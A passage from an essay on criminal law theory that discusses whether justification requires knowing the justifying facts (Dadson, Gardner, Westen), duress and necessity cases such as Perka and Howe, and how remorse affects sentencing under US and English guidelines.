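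Westen settles this by asking why the law punishes failed attempts less severely. His answer, taken from Plato's *Laws*, is that an attacker who misses deserves as much punishment as one who hits, but his community is rightly relieved that nobody died and expresses that relief through a lighter sentence. Jill's community is also relieved, since an innocent man is alive because of her, so Westen concludes that she should be punished only for an attempt.

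This is a good argument for sentencing Jill more leniently but a weaker one for calling her justified, since people can be relieved that Earl is dead and still think she had no right to shoot him. Smith also imagines how astonished a jury would be to hear that a modern Dadson, who had deliberately shot a man, was not guilty of unlawfully shooting him but was guilty of *attempting* to do so.

Gardner bases the reasons theory on the principle of rationality that people should always act for at least one reason that the opposing reasons do not defeat. The danger to Earl's rival was such a reason, but Jill didn't act on it. Even if she mentions it in court, she still has to name a good reason that she did act on, and she has none. *Justification*, an encyclopedia entry on the legal theory, gives the example of a patient who hits his doctor because he is angry about the fee. Unknown to him, the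 doctor was about to kill him by injecting air into his veins. On the entry's view, a justification is a good reason for breaking a rule, and the patient didn't have one because he didn't know about the injection.

Gardner's argument has a difficulty. He says that principles of rationality are valuable because following them makes us more likely to do what we have most reason to do. Jill broke the principle but, by luck, did what there was most reason to do. A defender of the deeds theory can therefore say that the fault was in her reasoning and not in the shooting.

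*Intention and Permissibility* (Saemi 2009) takes an intermediate position, although it concerns moral permissibility and not criminal liability. On Saemi's view, a person acts impermissibly if he intentionally does something of a forbidden kind without also intentionally doing something that would justify it. Suppose a man burns his neighbour's cornfield out of malice, and the burnt strip happens to stop a forest fire from reaching the town. Saemi thinks he acted impermissibly, because he burned the field intentionally but saved the town by accident. Saemi contrasts him with Judith Jarvis Thomson's character Alfred, who gives his dying wife what he thinks is poison but is actually the only cure for her illness. Saemi thinks Alfred acts permissibly, because he isn't killing his wife and has done nothing else of a forbidden kind.

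Saemi's distinction is close to the one between Dadson and Deller. The arsonist did something that needs justification, whereas Alfred only cured someone. Alfred would still be guilty of attempted murder in law, and many people would find it strange to say that he did nothing wrong.

### Why the reasons theory doesn't ask about reluctance

Under the reasons theory, justification depends on what the defendant believed and what he was trying to do, not on whether he was reluctant. In 1985 the Court of Appeal in Northern Ireland considered the case of Private Thain, a soldier who had shot dead an unarmed man running away from him. Thain said that he fired in self-defence because he thought the man was reaching for a pistol, but the judges didn't believe him. His lawyer argued that the shot might still have been reasonable force for making an arrest. But Thain had testified that he had decided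 against shooting to make an arrest, so the court refused to let him rely on that purpose, and it didn't need to consider whether he had been reluctant to shoot.

Similarly, weeping as he took aim would not have justified Dadson's shot, because he would still have known nothing about the thief's convictions. If he had known about them and fired to make the arrest, he would have been justified even if he enjoyed the chase. Gardner says an act can be justified even if the agent's reason for it is "banal, trivial, and unimpressive", as long as that reason is undefeated, but he thinks credit requires more.

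Gardner's theory also explains why reluctance has no part in justification. People can act for the reasons in favour of an act, but only in spite of the reasons against it. The law can therefore require a defendant to have acted for the reasons in favour of his act, but it makes no sense to require him to have acted for the reasons against it. The floodgate official's reluctance is a response to one of the reasons against opening the gate, so on this theory it does not help to justify her.

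Gardner, who accepts that an act can be both justified and wrong, thinks a person with a complete justification for an act may bitterly regret it, but he doesn't make regret a condition of the justification.

### Duress

Someone who pleads duress says that he committed the crime only because of a threat. According to Smith, the threat must be of death or serious violence, and serious enough to overcome ordinary powers of resistance. This is more exact than the English judges' statement that the threat must have "overborne" the defendant's will, which adds to the impression that the plea is an appeal to reluctance.

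Unwillingness is therefore not enough for a defence of duress. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to reveal a bank clerk's affair unless she steals from the safe. She may be miserable as she does it, but she has no defence of duress, because this is the wrong kind of threat. Suppose instead that robbers put a gun to a taxi driver's head and make him drive their getaway car. He would never have done it otherwise, but halfway through he discovers that he loves driving at that speed. He still seems to have the defence, since he is driving because of the gun.

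The threat must also be the reason for the crime. In one of Smith's examples, a man with a grudge stands outside his enemy's house with a brick. Someone behind him threatens to shoot him unless he throws it through the window. The man is hard of hearing and doesn't notice the threat, but throws the brick anyway. He can't plead duress, because the threat had no effect on him.

Gardner treats duress in its central form as unjustified action out of *justified* fear. The defence depends on how much courage the defendant could fairly be expected to show, and people expect more from a police officer than from an ordinary member of the public. A defendant who gave in to a feeble threat because he was unusually timid has a weaker defence than one who gave in to a terrible threat, even though he may have been more frightened and more reluctant.

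The related defence of necessity also depends on the danger. In *Perka v The Queen* (1984), which Smith discusses, smugglers were taking cannabis by sea from Colombia to a point off Alaska when their ship developed engine trouble in bad weather. It ran aground on the Canadian coast and seemed about to capsize, so they unloaded the cannabis on shore. They presumably had no wish to bring it to Canada. But the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order for a new trial, because the trial judge had wrongly excluded evidence about the engines' condition. If the engines had been working, there might have been no emergency, even if the smugglers did not want to land.

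English law does not allow duress as a defence to murder. The House of Lords allowed it in 1975 for people who had only helped a killer, but reversed this in *Howe* in 1987. Smith reports the criticism that the judges asked the wrong question. They refused the defence, however grave the threat, because they could never approve of killing an innocent person, but a court can excuse someone without approving of what he did. Smith thinks a criminal court should ask whether someone who kills an innocent person to save his own life always deserves to be condemned as a murderer.

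The rule is harsh on someone like Bill, the airline passenger in the experiments by Woolfolk and colleagues, whom hijackers ordered to shoot his friend. An English court would convict him of murder even if he was horrified and eight armed men gave him no realistic choice. It would have to sentence him to life, and could consider the threat only when setting the minimum time he must serve.

In *The Unity of Motive*, Güver (2024) describes a similar result where the motive was compassion. Frances Inglis's son was in a coma after falling out of an ambulance. Although his doctors were initially hopeful, she was so distraught that she injected him with a lethal dose of heroin to end what she saw as his suffering. The court held that her motive was irrelevant to whether she had committed murder, because she had intended to kill him. Güver thinks this is a mistake, but it is the orthodox position,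 and it allows motive to affect the sentence. The Court of Appeal upheld Inglis's conviction and reduced her minimum term from nine years to five.

### What remorse is worth at sentencing

Remorse can also affect the sentence. In American federal courts, the judge works out an offence level, based mainly on the seriousness of the crime, and uses it with the offender's criminal record to look up a range of months in a table. The judge must consider this range but need not follow it. Under section 3E1.1 of the United States Sentencing Guidelines, the offence level falls by two if the defendant clearly demonstrates "acceptance of responsibility". It falls by one more if it was at least 16 before this reduction and the prosecution confirms that an early guilty plea saved it from preparing for trial.

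Suppose that every other adjustment leaves an embezzler at level 22, in the lowest category of criminal record.

| What she does | Offence level | Range in months |
|---|---|---|
| Does not accept responsibility | 22 | 41 to 51 |
| Accepts responsibility | 20 | 33 to 41 |
| Accepts responsibility and pleads guilty early | 19 | 30 to 37 |

The full reduction takes 11 months off the bottom of the range and 14 off the top. These figures come from the manual that took effect in November 2025. The Sentencing Commission usually amends the manual each November, and judges normally apply the edition in force on the day of sentencing.

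Accepting responsibility isn't the same as feeling remorse. The official commentary lists factors for judges to consider, including whether the defendant admitted the crime truthfully, repaid the money, and acted promptly. The reduction is not meant for someone who denies the facts at trial, loses, and "only then admits guilt and expresses remorse". A remorseless embezzler who confesses and repays the fund could therefore get all three levels, while a remorseful one who panics and denies everything until the verdict would usually get none.

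In England and Wales, the Sentencing Council treats remorse separately from a guilty plea. Under its guidance at the end of 2025, remorse was a mitigating factor with no fixed value. The court had to be satisfied that the remorse was genuine, and the offender's word alone might not be enough. The Council also warned that nerves, a learning disability or a mental disorder can affect how remorseful someone looks. Its 2017 guideline on guilty pleas sets a reduction of up to a third for pleading guilty at the first opportunity, which the judge applies after any reduction for remorse.

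Suppose two embezzlers each face 36 months and plead guilty at once. The judge takes three months off one sentence for remorse, and the plea then reduces the remaining 33 months by a third, to 22. The other embezzler gets only the reduction for the plea and is sentenced to 24 months. In this example, remorse shortens the sentence by two months and the plea by about a year.

### Whether remorse should reduce a sentence

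Many people object that remorse is easy to fake, especially when it could take months off a prison sentence. Courts can reduce this problem by looking for remorse that involves sacrifice, such as selling the house to repay the pensioners before the police arrive. A further objection would remain even if judges could always tell who was sincere. The embezzler stole the same sum from the same people whether or not she is sorry, so her remorse has no bearing on the gravity of her crime.

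One reply comes from communicative theories of punishment, which hold that a court should use its sentence to tell the offender that what she did was wrong. If she already understands this, there may be less to tell her. However, R. A. Duff, the best-known defender of such a theory, thinks that repentant offenders should still be punished, partly because accepting punishment is a way of apologising in earnest. Hannah Maslen, in *Remorse, Penal Theory and Sentencing* (2015), treats punishment as more of a dialogue, in which the court should respond to what the offender expresses. If a friend sincerely apologises for losing your book, it would be obtuse to go on scolding her as if she hadn't. Maslen's view gives the judge a good reason to speak differently to a remorseful embezzler, but it is less clear that the embezzler should also get a shorter prison sentence.

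Another reply is that remorseful people are less likely to reoffend. On this view, remorse is relevant even though it doesn't make the theft any less serious, but only as evidence of future risk, and better evidence could replace it. If neither embezzler will ever again be allowed to handle other people's money, the remorseless one may be no more dangerous than the other.

The argument from risk also causes trouble for innocent people. Someone wrongly convicted can't honestly express remorse, and a judge who treated this as a sign of danger would punish him for telling the truth. The English guidance says that a lack of remorse should never make a sentence longer. But this protection is partly nominal, because in the example the offender who shows no remorse still gets a sentence two months longer than the one who does.

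### How far the law is evidence about morality

Legal rules often have purposes that have little to do with whether an act was morally justified. Courts reward early guilty pleas largely because trials are expensive and hard on witnesses. Smith says that no rule of logic decided Dadson's case, and that whether a defendant must know the justifying facts is a matter of policy. A legislature might adopt the reasons theory just to discourage constables from shooting suspects before checking their records.

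Legal justification also differs from moral permissibility. Thorburn (2008), in *Justifications, Powers, and Authority*, cites two examples from Mitchell Berman. Criminal law does not recognise civil disobedience as justified, even when it is morally permissible. But it may justify a householder in using force against an old, deranged and disabled intruder, even when the householder could simply have retreated and morally should have. Thorburn adds that legal justification often depends on who has the authority to decide. A prison officer who locks up a guilty man before the court has sentenced him acts unlawfully, even if the court later imposes the same punishment.

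Difficulty of proof is unlikely to be the only reason courts don't ask whether a person who acted in self-defence was sorry to have to do it. It is hard to prove how a constable felt as he fired, but courts do examine feelings when they think feelings matter. They ask whether a defendant who pleads duress was really afraid, and whether an offender who says she is sorry means it.
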